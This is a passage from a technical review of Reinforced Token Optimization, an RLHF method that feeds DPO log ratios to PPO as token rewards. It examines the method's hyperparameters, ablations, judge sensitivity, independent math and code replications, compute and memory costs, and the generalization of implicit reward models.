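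PPO's policy learning rate is 60% higher than RTO's. OpenRLHF, whose open-source library Zhong and colleagues built their code on, published a Llama-3-8B model trained with PPO at RTO's policy learning rate, 0.0000005. That run used the same critic learning rate as both runs here and started from an SFT model of the same name. Zhong and colleagues may have found that PPO worked better at the higher rate, in which case the difference makes their comparison fairer. They list only the final values, so readers can't check whether both methods were tuned equally.

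The ablations omit RTO with $\beta_1 = 0$, which is standard PPO with the small reward model, the small critic and the lower learning rate. That run would settle most of these questions. Comparing it with RS-PPO would isolate the benefit of the token rewards, because the two would have the same total reward for every response.

The run with all DPO rewards at the end is a partial substitute. If it kept RTO's other settings, it used the same small models, learning rate and DPO information as RTO. It scored 21.09, only 1.6 points above the PPO baseline, a difference of less than one standard error. The other 5.9 points of RTO's 7.5-point lead appeared only when the rewards were given token by token. The confounds could still matter if they cancelled out, for example if the weaker reward model lowered the score by three points and the borrowed training of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct raised it by three.

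### A weak setting for DPO

RTO beats its own DPO model by 9.6 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, a larger lead than it has over PPO. Much of the lead over the DPO model could come from the choice of $\beta$. Zhong and colleagues trained the DPO model with $\beta = 0.1$ and used the same value for R-DPO and TDPO.

Qu and colleagues varied this setting while developing LSC-DPO, a method that adjusts $\beta$ during DPO training. They also trained Llama-3-8B for one pass over binarized UltraFeedback, with the same learning rate of 0.0000005, although their SFT model was weaker and their batches were half the size. Ordinary DPO gave these length-controlled scores:

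| $\beta$ in DPO training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 6.8 |
| 0.80 | 6.6 |
| 0.30 | 8.3 |
| 0.10 | 8.7 |
| 0.05 | 10.4 |
| 0.01 | 19.2 |

DPO improved the model by 1.9 points at $\beta = 0.1$ and by 12.4 points at $\beta = 0.01$, with no reinforcement learning and no second model. The 10.5-point difference is larger than RTO's lead over its DPO model.

The choice also affects how the baselines compare. In Zhong and colleagues' table, SimPO beats DPO by 8.1 points. With DPO at $\beta = 0.01$, Qu and colleagues find a difference of only 0.5 points between the two methods.

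These results support the earlier suggestion that RTO might beat its DPO model partly because that model stayed too close to the reference. That closeness doesn't explain the differences between the ablation runs, which all used the same DPO model and changed only the timing or total of its rewards. It remains unclear whether RTO would beat DPO with a well-chosen $\beta$. A DPO model with a smaller $\beta$ would also give larger log ratios, so $\beta_1 = 0.05$ might not remain a good scale for them.

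### Summarization

The summarization experiment uses Pythia-2.8B, fine-tuned first on Reddit posts and their summaries and then on human preferences between summaries. This version of RTO has no sequence-level score. Zhong and colleagues compare it with DPO, with standard PPO, and with DPPO, which gives the DPO model's log ratio for the whole summary as a reward at the last token. GPT-4 compared each pair of methods on 100 posts, with the two summaries in random order.

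| Opponent | RTO's win rate against it | Its win rate against the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT model | 67% | not applicable |
| DPO | 61% | 58% |
| PPO | 67% | 41% |
| DPPO | 67% | 51% |

With 100 comparisons, the standard error is nearly 5 points. The 95% interval for RTO's win rate is about 58% to 76% against PPO and 51% to 71% against DPO. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven as 61 to 39 about 3.5% of the time. RTO is therefore very likely better than this PPO run and probably better than this DPO model, but the size of either advantage is uncertain.

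A bigger problem is that PPO won only 41% of its comparisons with the SFT model from which it started, with an interval of about 31% to 51%. PPO training apparently did not improve the summaries and may have made them worse, so beating this baseline is weak evidence that a method improves on PPO in general.

A badly tuned PPO setup or a poor reward model seems at least as likely to have caused the failure as late rewards. Late rewards could be the cause, since DPPO did no better than the SFT model either. But summaries are short (the preferred summary in the paper's sample from the dataset has 27 words), so the reward arrives soon after every token, and credit assignment should be much easier than in chat.

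DPPO is the better comparison for RTO because the two runs use the same DPO model, learning rate and initial reward weights, and differ only in when the reward arrives. Zhong and colleagues plot the average scaled log ratio of the generated summaries during training. After one pass through the data, it is about 0.4 for RTO and −0.2 for DPPO.

The sign of these averages is informative. For a policy identical to the reference model, the average log ratio is

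$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}}\left[\log \frac{\pi_{\text{dpo}}(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] = -\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{dpo}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

which is never positive. Training therefore starts at or below zero, and DPPO was still below zero after a full pass. RTO raised the same quantity well above zero. This is good evidence that PPO, as configured here, optimizes DPO rewards faster when they arrive at every token. It isn't independent evidence of better summaries, because the plotted quantity is the reward that both runs were trying to increase. GPT-4's preference for RTO over DPPO in 67% of comparisons provides that evidence, with the same sampling error as before.

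RTO's win over DPO might come simply from exaggerating the DPO model's changes, as the optimum at these weights does. Zhong and colleagues do not report a DPO run with a smaller $\beta$ on this task, so their experiment can't show whether the improvement required reinforcement learning.

The early version of the paper reports a similar pattern for dialogue with Pythia-2.8B. With GPT-4 as the judge, RTO beat PPO in 61% of comparisons but DPO in only 51%, and PPO beat the SFT model in 42%. Zhong and colleagues also used a separate reward model, built on Mistral-7B, as a judge. By its scores, RTO won 60.0% of comparisons with PPO and 55.6% with DPO, and PPO won 51.3% with the SFT model. Both judges rated RTO above PPO and DPO, but only GPT-4 rated PPO below the SFT model.

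### A newer judge reverses the order

Both chat benchmarks use a version of GPT-4 as the judge, and GPT-4 also produced the UltraFeedback ratings used in training. A method can therefore score well by learning to produce responses that GPT-4 models rate highly, even if people or other models would rate them lower.

Qu and colleagues found that a different judge can change the result on Arena-Hard completely. OpenAI has retired the judge that earlier Arena-Hard comparisons of preference-tuning methods used. Qu and colleagues therefore had GPT-4.1 judge Llama-3-8B models that the developers of SimPO had released. They tested the models on the original Arena-Hard prompts and on the hard prompts from version 2.0 of the benchmark, which uses o3-mini as the opponent:

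| Model | Original Arena-Hard | Arena-Hard 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 26.4 | 9.2 |
| CPO | 22.4 | 7.4 |
| SimPO | 20.1 | 1.8 |
| DPO | 16.3 | 2.3 |
| R-DPO | 14.5 | 1.4 |
| IPO | 13.4 | 1.4 |
| ORPO | 12.4 | 1.1 |
| KTO | 10.3 | 0.7 |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7 | 0.5 |

All eight preference-tuned models scored below the SFT model on both versions. On the original prompts, even the 95% interval of the best one, CPO, was below the SFT model's. But in Zhong and colleagues' results, every preference-tuned model, including versions of DPO, R-DPO and SimPO, beat its SFT model on Arena-Hard.

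DPO scores 16.3 here, below the SFT model's 26.4, whereas Zhong and colleagues report an improvement for DPO. That difference is more than twice RTO's 4.1-point lead over PPO, so a lead of four points with one judge is weak evidence about what another judge would prefer. The two sets of results come from different models, including different SFT models, so they don't show that RTO would fall below its starting point with GPT-4.1 as judge. Nor do they show that GPT-4.1 is a better judge than its predecessor. Because Zhong and colleagues released their models, other researchers can check RTO's lead with newer judges, or with people, without retraining them.

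## Independent training runs and their costs

The RTO results discussed so far all come from its inventors. In *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*, Jin, Hu and Paschalidis (2026) trained their own RTO models on math and programming problems. They use RTO, PPO and DPO as baselines for a new method, distributionally robust token optimization (DRTO), so they have a reason to favor DRTO over RTO, but not to favor PPO or DPO over RTO. On most of their tests, RTO and PPO score too close to tell which method is better, and RTO takes longer to train.

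### Math problems

The math runs start from the same fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B as the chat runs by the method's inventors. They train on 10,000 prompts from OpenMathInstruct, a collection of math problems with solutions. GSM8K, the test closest to the training data, has grade-school word problems. One variation on it adds a prompt to reason step by step, and another translates the problems into Spanish. MATH-500 has harder competition problems, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions. Two of the baselines, DAPO and FlowRL, are newer reinforcement learning methods that don't use DPO token rewards.

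| Model | GSM8K | GSM8K, step by step | GSM8K, Spanish | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 61.4 | 64.8 | 63.6 | 17.4 | 24.8 |
| DPO | 73.9 | 76.4 | 66.4 | 20.1 | 20.7 |
| PPO | 73.2 | 75.2 | 65.6 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| RTO | 73.2 | 74.4 | 66.0 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| FlowRL | 75.9 | 76.2 | 66.0 | 19.2 | 28.8 |
| DAPO | 78.0 | 76.8 | 64.0 | 19.4 | 25.3 |

RTO and PPO tie on GSM8K and differ by at most one point elsewhere. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, so the standard error of a difference between two models is about 1.7 points. RTO leads by one problem out of 250 on the Spanish test and by one question out of 198 on GPQA.

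DPO beats RTO on four of the five tests, by 0.4 to 2.1 points, but none of these leads is clear on its own. The 2.1-point lead is also slightly suspect, since no whole number of correct answers out of 500 gives 20.1%. DPO loses only on GPQA, by 5.6 points. That gap isn't clear either, because guessing among GPQA's four options would score 25%, and every model in the table is within 1.5 standard errors of that. RTO needs a DPO model anyway, and a developer who had trained one would have gained nothing measurable on these tests by going on to the PPO stage.

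The comparison with PPO avoids some of the problems of the inventors' chat comparison. Jin and colleagues give RTO and PPO the same reward model, critic initialization, learning rates and KL weight. The one remaining difference is that PPO collects 512 responses per round and RTO collects 256. Both train on 256 at a time, so some of PPO's updates use responses from a slightly older policy, which would favor RTO if it has any effect.

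The recipe also differs from the inventors' in other ways. The policy's learning rate is 0.00001, 20 times as high as in the original chat runs. An additional loss term, with weight 0.05, discourages the policy from drifting away from its pretraining data. Jin and colleagues also clip the DPO token reward at 0.05, a limit that Zhong and colleagues do not list among their settings. If the clip came after scaling by $\beta_1 = 0.05$, any log ratio beyond ±1 would count as ±1, so a token with a log ratio of −2 would receive a reward of −0.05 instead of −0.1. If the clip came before scaling, no token's DPO reward could go beyond ±0.0025, and RTO would hardly differ from PPO. Either way, the clipped rewards no longer add up to the log ratio of the whole response.

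The source of the token rewards may matter more. Jin and colleagues say in the main text that they trained all the math methods on OpenMathInstruct, but their appendix lists UltraFeedback as the data for DPO. UltraFeedback consists mostly of general chat prompts, so the DPO model would reward tokens typical of well-rated chat answers, whether or not they make a calculation correct. This makes the math runs a hard test for RTO, and we can't infer from a tie with PPO how RTO would do with a DPO model trained on preferences between solutions. But if the DPO model in the table is the same one, its chat training raised its GSM8K score by 12.5 points, so its preferences had some relevance to math.

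Jin and colleagues also plot the total reward per response during training, which stays near zero for PPO and below zero for RTO for most of the run. These levels aren't comparable, because RTO's total includes the DPO token rewards, which average zero or less at the start. The plots also don't suggest that RTO learns faster. PPO and RTO both need more than twice as many steps as DRTO to reach 80% of their own highest reward. This experiment does not support the inventors' claim that RTO needs only an eighth of the data, although it did not vary the amount of data.

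RTO does better when the training and test problems come from the same source. In a separate experiment, Jin and colleagues train on GSM8K's training set and test on its test set. RTO scores 80.2, PPO 78.1, DPO 76.8 and the SFT model 63.3. RTO leads PPO by about 28 problems, or 1.3 standard errors, and DPO by 2.1 standard errors. This is the most favorable outside comparison for RTO, but it too comes from one run per method. Jin and colleagues do not state whether they also retrained the DPO model that supplied the token rewards.

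### DRTO with and without the token rewards

DRTO keeps RTO's reward and changes how PPO averages its loss. It splits each response into up to eight spans of at least 16 tokens, cutting at tokens the policy gave a probability below 5%. These tokens often begin a new step of reasoning. PPO normally averages the loss over all tokens of a response and then over responses. DRTO instead averages the loss within each span and gives more weight to the spans with the highest loss.

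The weights come from distributionally robust optimization, which minimizes the worst average loss that any reweighting within a set distance of the original weights could produce. DRTO has two versions, which measure this distance by KL divergence or by chi-squared divergence. The chi-squared version minimizes

$$\bar L + \sqrt{\rho}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(L) + \delta},$$

where $\bar L$ and $\mathrm{Var}(L)$ are the mean and variance of the span losses, $\rho$ is the permitted distance and $\delta$ is a small constant for numerical stability. Suppose there are only two spans, with losses of 0.1 and 0.3. Ordinary averaging gives each a weight of 50%. At the published settings, the chi-squared version gives the second span about 66%, and the KL version gives it about 57%.

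At the start of an update, a token's PPO loss is the negative of its advantage. A span with a high loss is therefore worse than expected by PPO's current estimate, and DRTO gives more weight to making such spans less likely.

To find out whether DRTO still needs the DPO token rewards, Jin and colleagues apply the same reweighting to standard PPO, which they call DRPPO. Comparing DRTO with DRPPO measures the effect of the token rewards under the robust loss:

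| Model | DPO token rewards | GSM8K | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | No | 73.2 | 17.0 | 25.8 |
| RTO | Yes | 73.2 | 18.0 | 26.3 |
| DRPPO, KL | No | 77.0 | 15.8 | 25.8 |
| DRTO, KL | Yes | 77.3 | 18.8 | 26.3 |
| DRPPO, chi-squared | No | 77.4 | 14.2 | 26.8 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | Yes | 78.7 | 22.4 | 27.3 |

The method with token rewards scores higher in every pair except PPO and RTO on GSM8K. Only the 8.2-point difference on MATH-500 in the chi-squared version, about 3.4 standard errors, is larger than the choice of test problems would explain. Jin and colleagues conclude that the token rewards are indispensable to DRTO.

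The GSM8K scores don't fit that conclusion well. Chi-squared DRTO scores 5.5 points above PPO, and DRPPO, which uses no DPO model, scores 4.2 points above PPO. On MATH-500, the difference between the two is large partly because DRPPO scores below both PPO and the SFT model. With one run of each, we can't tell whether the token rewards protected the policy from harm that the reweighting did on harder problems or the chi-squared DRPPO run just went badly.

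DRTO's lead over RTO is also hard to interpret because DRTO uses rollout batches of 512 instead of 256 and a KL weight of 0.005 instead of 0.01. The lower KL weight raises $\beta_1/\beta_2$ from 5 to 10, so the best policy would move further from the reference model even without the robust loss.

### Programming problems

For the programming runs, Jin and colleagues train Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, on 5,000 prompts from the UltraInteract dataset. The reward model and the critic have 1.7 billion parameters. HumanEval and MBPP test the writing of short Python functions and programs, and LiveCodeBench uses competition problems.

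| Model | HumanEval | MBPP | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 84.76 | 69.40 | 40.54 |
| DPO | 78.05 | 70.60 | 24.13 |
| PPO | 84.15 | 68.60 | 37.84 |
| RTO | 87.80 | 60.60 | 37.84 |
| FlowRL | 84.76 | 59.60 | 39.96 |
| DAPO | 85.98 | 62.60 | 40.93 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 88.41 | 69.00 | 39.96 |
| DRTO, KL | 85.37 | 70.20 | 40.54 |

The clearest difference between RTO and PPO in any of these experiments is on MBPP, where RTO solves 40 fewer of the 500 problems, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. RTO solves six more of the 164 problems on HumanEval, which is less than one standard error, and the two tie on LiveCodeBench.

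The token rewards may not have caused that loss. FlowRL and DAPO also score around 60 on MBPP without using them. Both versions of DRTO use token rewards and score about as well as the SFT model. PPO scores slightly below the SFT model on all three tests, so it isn't a strong baseline here.

It is also unclear what reward RTO received in these runs. The main text has the policy start from a "DPO-tuned reference policy", whereas the appendix has it start from Qwen3-8B. Jin and colleagues give only one formula for the reward, the published one with $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ in the denominator, and its effect depends on which model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is:

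- If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same DPO model that supplies the token rewards, every log ratio is $\log 1 = 0$. RTO would then have the same reward as PPO, and any difference in their scores would come from the batch size or from chance.
- If $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is Qwen3-8B but the policy starts as the DPO model, the KL term begins by cancelling part of the token reward. At weights of 0.05 and 0.01, each token's reward starts at 0.04 times its log ratio. The policy also has less to learn from these rewards, because it already has the DPO model's preferences.
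- If the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ both start as Qwen3-8B, the runs use RTO as its inventors defined it.

The LiveCodeBench scores fit the last case best. RTO and PPO would both have gained almost 14 points from 5,000 prompts if they had started from a DPO model that scored 24.13, but would have lost fewer than three if they had started from one that scored near 40.54. This inference is indirect, so the programming results provide little evidence for or against DPO token rewards.

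### Other work on token rewards

Jin and colleagues appear to be the only outside group to have published runs of the full RTO recipe, although tests of Q-RM, a separately trained token reward model, compare it with DPO log ratios. Newer papers on token rewards tend to use other baselines. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) introduces P2T, which extracts token rewards from an existing model that judges reasoning steps. It compares P2T with two other token-reward methods but not with RTO. *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients* (2026) uses P2T and RED as its token-credit baselines and reports averages over three random seeds, which the RTO experiments lack.

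A method similar to RTO provides some independent evidence that the timing of rewards matters. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) takes token rewards from the output scores of a supervised fine-tuned model, so it needs no preference pairs. On four base models, a policy that received these rewards at each token did better than one that received their total only at the end. The policies were compared using GPT-4o's preferences on three sets of instructions and scores on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation. This agrees with the chat ablation in the original RTO work, in which delaying all the DPO rewards to the last token removed most of RTO's lead. The result doesn't show that the log ratios of a DPO model in particular make good rewards.

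### Training time

Jin and colleagues measured training times for the math runs on identical hardware:

| Method | Time | Relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2 h 07 min | 0.30 |
| PPO | 6 h 58 min | 1.00 |
| RTO | 10 h 00 min | 1.44 |
| DRTO, chi-squared | 11 h 36 min | 1.67 |
| DRTO, KL | 11 h 41 min | 1.68 |
| DAPO | 35 h 55 min | 5.16 |
| FlowRL | 48 h 38 min | 6.98 |

They call these times "end-to-end" but do not say whether RTO's ten hours include training the DPO model. If the ten hours include that training, the PPO stage took 7 hours 53 minutes, 13% longer than standard PPO. If not, the PPO stage took 44% longer than standard PPO, and a developer starting from scratch would need 12 hours 7 minutes in total.

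A rough count of operations favors the shorter estimate. Computing a token's probability takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. With an eight-billion-parameter policy, reference model, reward model and critic, PPO needs about 176 billion operations per response token if it trains on each response once:

- The policy accounts for 80 billion, because it generates the token, recomputes its probability and then trains on it.
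- The critic accounts for 64 billion, for its prediction and its training.
- The reference model and the reward model add 16 billion each.

RTO's extra pass through the DPO model adds another 16 billion, or 9%. If the reward model and critic have only one billion parameters each, the same pass adds 15%. Both figures are much closer to 13% than to 44%. But RTO's smaller rollout batches may have slowed it down, and longer responses would have too, so the count doesn't settle the question.

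RTO adds little training time compared with what DAPO and FlowRL add, but a comparison at equal training time would still be fairer. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that such a comparison can reverse a result. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a reward that scores each step of a solution by sampling continuations from it. After the same number of updates, this reward was ahead of standard GRPO, which gives every token of a solution the same credit. After the same training time, it was 7.8 points behind, because the extra continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated. None of the four dense rewards they tested beat GRPO at equal training time.

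RTO generates no additional text, so its disadvantage is far smaller than that. But neither Zhong and colleagues nor Jin and colleagues report how PPO would have performed if trained for as long as RTO.

### Memory

Zhong and colleagues argue that RTO needs about the same overall resources as standard RLHF, because its much smaller critic offsets the DPO model and the additional reward model. In their chat runs, PPO uses four models with eight billion parameters each and trains two of them, the policy and the critic. RTO uses three models of that size (the policy, the reference model and the DPO model), plus a reward model and a critic with one billion parameters each.

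These sizes are rounded. On Hugging Face, the released PPO policy (RTO-RL's *Llama3 8B PPO*) has 8.03 billion parameters, and the larger reward model (RTO-RL's *Llama3 8B RewardModel*) has 7.5 billion. This reward model is smaller than the policy because it lacks a language model's large output layer.

Trained models need much more memory than frozen ones. In a typical setup with 16-bit weights and the Adam optimizer, a trained parameter needs about 16 bytes for the weight, its gradient and the optimizer state, compared with two bytes for a frozen parameter. The table applies these figures to both methods, with both the larger and the smaller reward model and critic. It excludes memory for activations and text generation.

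| Method | Reward model and critic | Parameters held | Parameters trained | Memory | Operations per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, as in the chat runs | 8 billion each | 32 billion | 16 billion | 288 GB | 176 billion |
| RTO, as in the chat runs | 1 billion each | 26 billion | 9 billion | 178 GB | 122 billion |
| PPO with the small models | 1 billion each | 18 billion | 9 billion | 162 GB | 106 billion |
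| RTO with the large models | 8 billion each | 40 billion | 16 billion | 304 GB | 192 billion |

As configured in the chat runs, RTO needs 110 GB less memory than PPO. Its smaller critic and reward model reduce memory use by 112 GB and 14 GB, while the DPO model adds 16 GB. PPO could use the same small critic and reward model, and would then need less memory and computation than RTO. With models of equal size, RTO always needs memory for one more frozen model and computation for one more pass over each response.

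The argument of Zhong and colleagues could still hold if small models hurt RTO less than PPO. This is plausible because the DPO model has eight billion parameters and could supply information that a small reward model misses. The chat experiments don't test this, because they include no PPO run with the small models. In the programming runs, Jin and colleagues ran PPO with a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model and critic, and it didn't improve on the SFT model. However, they report no run with larger ones for comparison.

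The summarization variant has no separate reward model, so it uses four models, the same number as standard PPO, and needs only one stage of preference training before the PPO stage.

All these estimates are totals for the whole machine. Zhong and colleagues ran their experiments on eight 80 GB A100 GPUs and moved Adam's optimizer state to CPU memory, which reduces GPU memory use but slows training somewhat.

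### Tuning

RTO adds one weight to those of standard PPO. Zhong and colleagues suggest setting $\beta_3$ to 1, because only the ratios between the weights matter, and choosing $\beta_2$ as one would for PPO. They recommend keeping the remaining weight, $\beta_1$, small so that the DPO token rewards don't dominate. They expect it to need very little tuning, but they report no experiment that varies it, so readers can't tell how much worse RTO would do at 0.02 or 0.2.

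The two groups' choices of token-reward weight don't show how the weight affects results. RTO's inventors use 0.05 for chat and 0.1 for summarization, but these setups also differ in the model, the data and whether there is a sequence-level score. Jin and colleagues keep 0.05 for math despite the new task and a much higher learning rate. RTO's tie with PPO on math might therefore mean that token rewards don't help on this task, or that 0.05 was the wrong weight.

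Developers who retrain the DPO model may also have to tune the PPO stage again. If the log ratios double, for example, they have to halve $\beta_1$ to keep the token rewards at the same size. The clip used in the math runs limits the effect of extreme log ratios, but developers have to choose that setting too.

Tuning can take more time than the difference between single runs. At the speeds Jin and colleagues measured, training one DPO model and trying four values of $\beta_1$ would take between 34 and 42 hours, depending on whether their ten-hour figure includes DPO training. Four PPO runs with different learning rates or KL weights would take 28 hours.

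## Tests of the DPO log ratio as a reward signal

RTO's extra computation is worthwhile only if the DPO log ratio is a good reward. Some researchers have measured how often it ranks the better of two responses higher, and others have trained policies on it. On unfamiliar text, it usually ranks responses less accurately than a sequence-level reward model does, but ranking accuracy does not reliably predict which reward trains the best policy.

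### Why PPO is a demanding use

Various other language models wrote the responses in UltraFeedback, so the policy's text already differs from the DPO model's training data when PPO begins. PPO then widens the difference by raising the probability of whatever the reward favors, including text that the DPO model overrates.

Suppose the DPO model gives one style of answer 2 points too much reward, and 1% of the policy's responses have that style at first. The average error is then 0.02 points. If PPO raises the share to 50%, the average error becomes 1 point, even though the DPO model is frozen. The KL penalty slows this drift, but in RTO's chat recipe it has only a fifth of the weight of the DPO token reward.

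When Rafailov and colleagues introduced DPO, they left open how well it generalizes to unfamiliar data compared with an explicit reward model. Their early results suggested that DPO policies generalize about as well as PPO policies. Those results measured the quality of the answers a DPO model writes, whereas RTO uses the DPO model to score answers written by another model.

### Accuracy on new prompts and responses

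Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the two kinds of reward directly. They trained a DPO model and a sequence-level reward model from each of three language models (Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B), using the same preference pairs for both. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, Chatbot Arena conversations or HH-RLHF. They tested each model on held-out pairs from its own training dataset and on five other datasets, with three random seeds. Accuracy is the share of test pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, so guessing gives 50%.

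The table gives their results for training on UltraFeedback, followed by the average over all nine combinations of model and training data:

| Model | Same dataset, DPO | Same dataset, reward model | Other datasets, DPO | Other datasets, reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 74.8 | 77.5 | 62.0 | 65.6 |
| Gemma-7B | 79.9 | 82.5 | 67.7 | 69.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 81.7 | 81.6 | 66.4 | 69.2 |
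| Average of all nine | 76.7 | 76.6 | 63.5 | 66.3 |

On familiar data, the DPO model and the reward model are equally accurate on average, but the reward model was more accurate in more than 90% of the comparisons on the other datasets. Lin and colleagues report that under distribution shift, the DPO model was 3 points less accurate on average and 7 points less accurate at most.

On other datasets, the reward model's accuracy falls by about 10 points and the DPO model's by about 13. The difference is small compared with either drop, so drift is a problem for standard PPO too, and the log ratio makes it somewhat worse.

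The Gemma-2B DPO model trained on Chatbot Arena conversations was an exception. It was about a point more accurate than the reward model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset, and 3.8 points more accurate on RewardBench, a collection of harder tests. When the training data was UltraFeedback instead, the reward model led on RewardBench by 5.7 points.

RTO takes its PPO prompts from the preference data, so the responses change more than the prompts do. Lin and colleagues tested a change in responses separately by keeping UltraFeedback's prompts, generating new responses with two versions of Llama-3-8B, and having GPT-4 choose between them. The DPO model was again less accurate than the reward model. It was also less accurate when the researchers trained both models on summaries of Reddit posts and tested them on summaries of news articles.

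They then checked whether the difference affects a policy. In iterative DPO, the current policy generates several responses to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and DPO trains on pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses. A Gemma-2B policy scored 10.1 on length-controlled AlpacaEval after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised this to 13.9 when the sequence-level reward model scored the responses, but only to 11.1 when the DPO log ratio was used instead. This procedure uses only the total log ratio of each response, so it doesn't test whether the per-token values would help PPO.

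### Reliance on particular tokens

In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of the deficit. One possible explanation was that a DPO model has a harder task, since it seems to have to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, while a reward model only has to recognize them.

They prove that the log ratio can separate correct answers from incorrect ones even if the model remains very unlikely to write a correct one. For the log ratio to rate every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin $\delta$, the total probability of correct answers has to grow by at most a factor of $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\delta = \beta = 0.1$, that factor is about 2.7. A model that writes a correct answer once in a billion attempts can therefore learn to rate all correct answers above all incorrect ones while still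 writing a correct one less than three times in a billion. They confirmed this with a puzzle in which the model has to find a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Their DPO-trained model told valid routes from invalid ones with 99.3% accuracy, slightly better than the reward model's 98.0%, but could not produce a single valid route.

Their own explanation starts from how one training pair affects the score of a different response. A language model summarizes the text so far in a vector of numbers, its hidden representation. A sequence-level reward model computes its score from the vector $h$ for the complete response. If only the scoring layer is trained, one update on a pair changes the score of another response $\bar y$ by an amount proportional to

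$$\langle h_{\bar y},\; h_{y_w} - h_{y_l} \rangle.$$

The score rises if the vector for $\bar y$ is more similar to the preferred response's vector than to the rejected response's. Since these vectors reflect meaning, a paraphrase of a good answer should also score higher, even if the two share no words.

For a DPO model, the effect also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Suppose the preferred response has token $a$ at some point, the other response has token $b$ in the same context, and $p$ is the model's distribution over the next token there. The preferred response's contribution to the change in the log probability of $b$ is then proportional to

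$$\mathbb{1}[a=b] - p_a - p_b + \sum_v p_v^2.$$

For example, let "yes" have a probability of 0.5, "sure" 0.4 and a third token 0.1. If training favors "yes", the coefficient for "yes" is $1 - 0.5 - 0.5 + 0.42 = 0.42$, but for "sure" it is $0 - 0.5 - 0.4 + 0.42 = -0.48$. The two words mean the same thing here, but rewarding one lowers the score of the other because the probabilities must sum to 1.

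Razin and colleagues prove a result for the extreme case in which every training response is a single token and the hidden representations stay fixed. The DPO model's accuracy stays at 50% on pairs of tokens that were not in the training responses, however long it trains. The reward model can rank such pairs correctly if the hidden representations separate good answers from bad ones.

They also tested the effect in a controlled experiment without those restrictions. They trained models to prefer answers that agree with a statement, using four fixed phrasings of agreement and four of disagreement. Both kinds of reward reached 100% accuracy on these phrasings. On new phrasings with the same meaning, the reward model stayed at 100%, while the DPO-trained model fell to about 2%. This is far below chance, so training had reversed the model's preferences for the new wording. But such a sharp contrast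 would rarely arise for a policy in RTO, because real preference data contain thousands of different responses.

### When the gap reverses

The results on ordinary chat data are less extreme. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with one to eight billion parameters, on 2,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They tested them on other UltraFeedback pairs, on paraphrases and translations of those pairs, and on math and programming:

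| Test data | DPO log ratio | Sequence-level reward model |
|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 64.6 | 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback, paraphrased | 57.9 | 68.7 |
| UltraFeedback, in French | 61.6 | 64.5 |
| UltraFeedback, in Spanish | 61.2 | 66.2 |
| RewardMATH | 59.3 | 59.4 |
| RewardBench, math | 73.7 | 51.3 |
| RewardBench, code | 83.0 | 75.4 |

On chat, the reward model is always more accurate than the log ratio. On math and code, the log ratio is equally accurate in one comparison and more accurate in two, by 22 points in one case. Razin and colleagues don't have an explanation for the two cases where it is more accurate. The math result is relevant to the outside RTO runs on math, which appear to have used a DPO model trained on UltraFeedback, because chat training evidently doesn't make a log ratio useless for comparing solutions.

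The chat results alone aren't strong evidence for the token explanation. If dependence on wording were the main problem, paraphrasing should widen the gap, but the gap stays at about 11 points after paraphrasing and narrows after translation. Razin and colleagues reply that ordinary test responses already differ in wording from the training responses, so dependence on wording affects the results before any paraphrasing.

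A second experiment gives Razin and colleagues stronger support. After training on RewardMATH, the reward model and the log ratio were both about 97% accurate on held-out RewardMATH pairs. On RewardBench's math pairs, which the researchers treat as the same subject in different wording, the reward model was 98.8% accurate and the log ratio was 51.5% accurate.

The 11-point gap that Razin and colleagues found on familiar chat data also conflicts with the results of Lin and colleagues, who found almost no gap on average. Razin and colleagues trained for five passes over 2,000 pairs, until the models fitted nearly all of them. RTO's chat DPO model made one pass over about 61,000 pairs, which is closer to the setup of Lin and colleagues. A deficit of a few points therefore seems a better estimate for RTO than 11 points.

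PPO probably produces the kind of shift that favors the reward model, because the prompts and subjects stay the same while the policy's wording changes. Neither group measured accuracy on responses from successive stages of a PPO run, which would be the most direct test.

### A separate model for scoring tokens

Accuracy on preference pairs tests only the total score of each response. In *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested rewards by training policies on them. They argue that a DPO model is a poor source of token rewards because it must also serve as a language model. A token can be very probable without being a good choice, as in a confident wrong answer. Dividing by the reference model's probability can also produce extreme values.

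Their alternative, the Q-function reward model (Q-RM), reads the text so far together with a candidate token and outputs a score $Z(s_h, y_h)$ that is not a probability. It learns from ordinary preference pairs. If $\bar Z(y)$ is the average score of the tokens in response $y$, training minimizes

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\bar Z(y_w) - \bar Z(y_l)] - \gamma\big),$$

with $\beta = 0.2$ and $\gamma = 2$. At these settings, the preferred response's average has to be 10 points higher before the model gives it even a 50% chance of winning. Averaging keeps long responses from winning by length alone, and there is no reference model.

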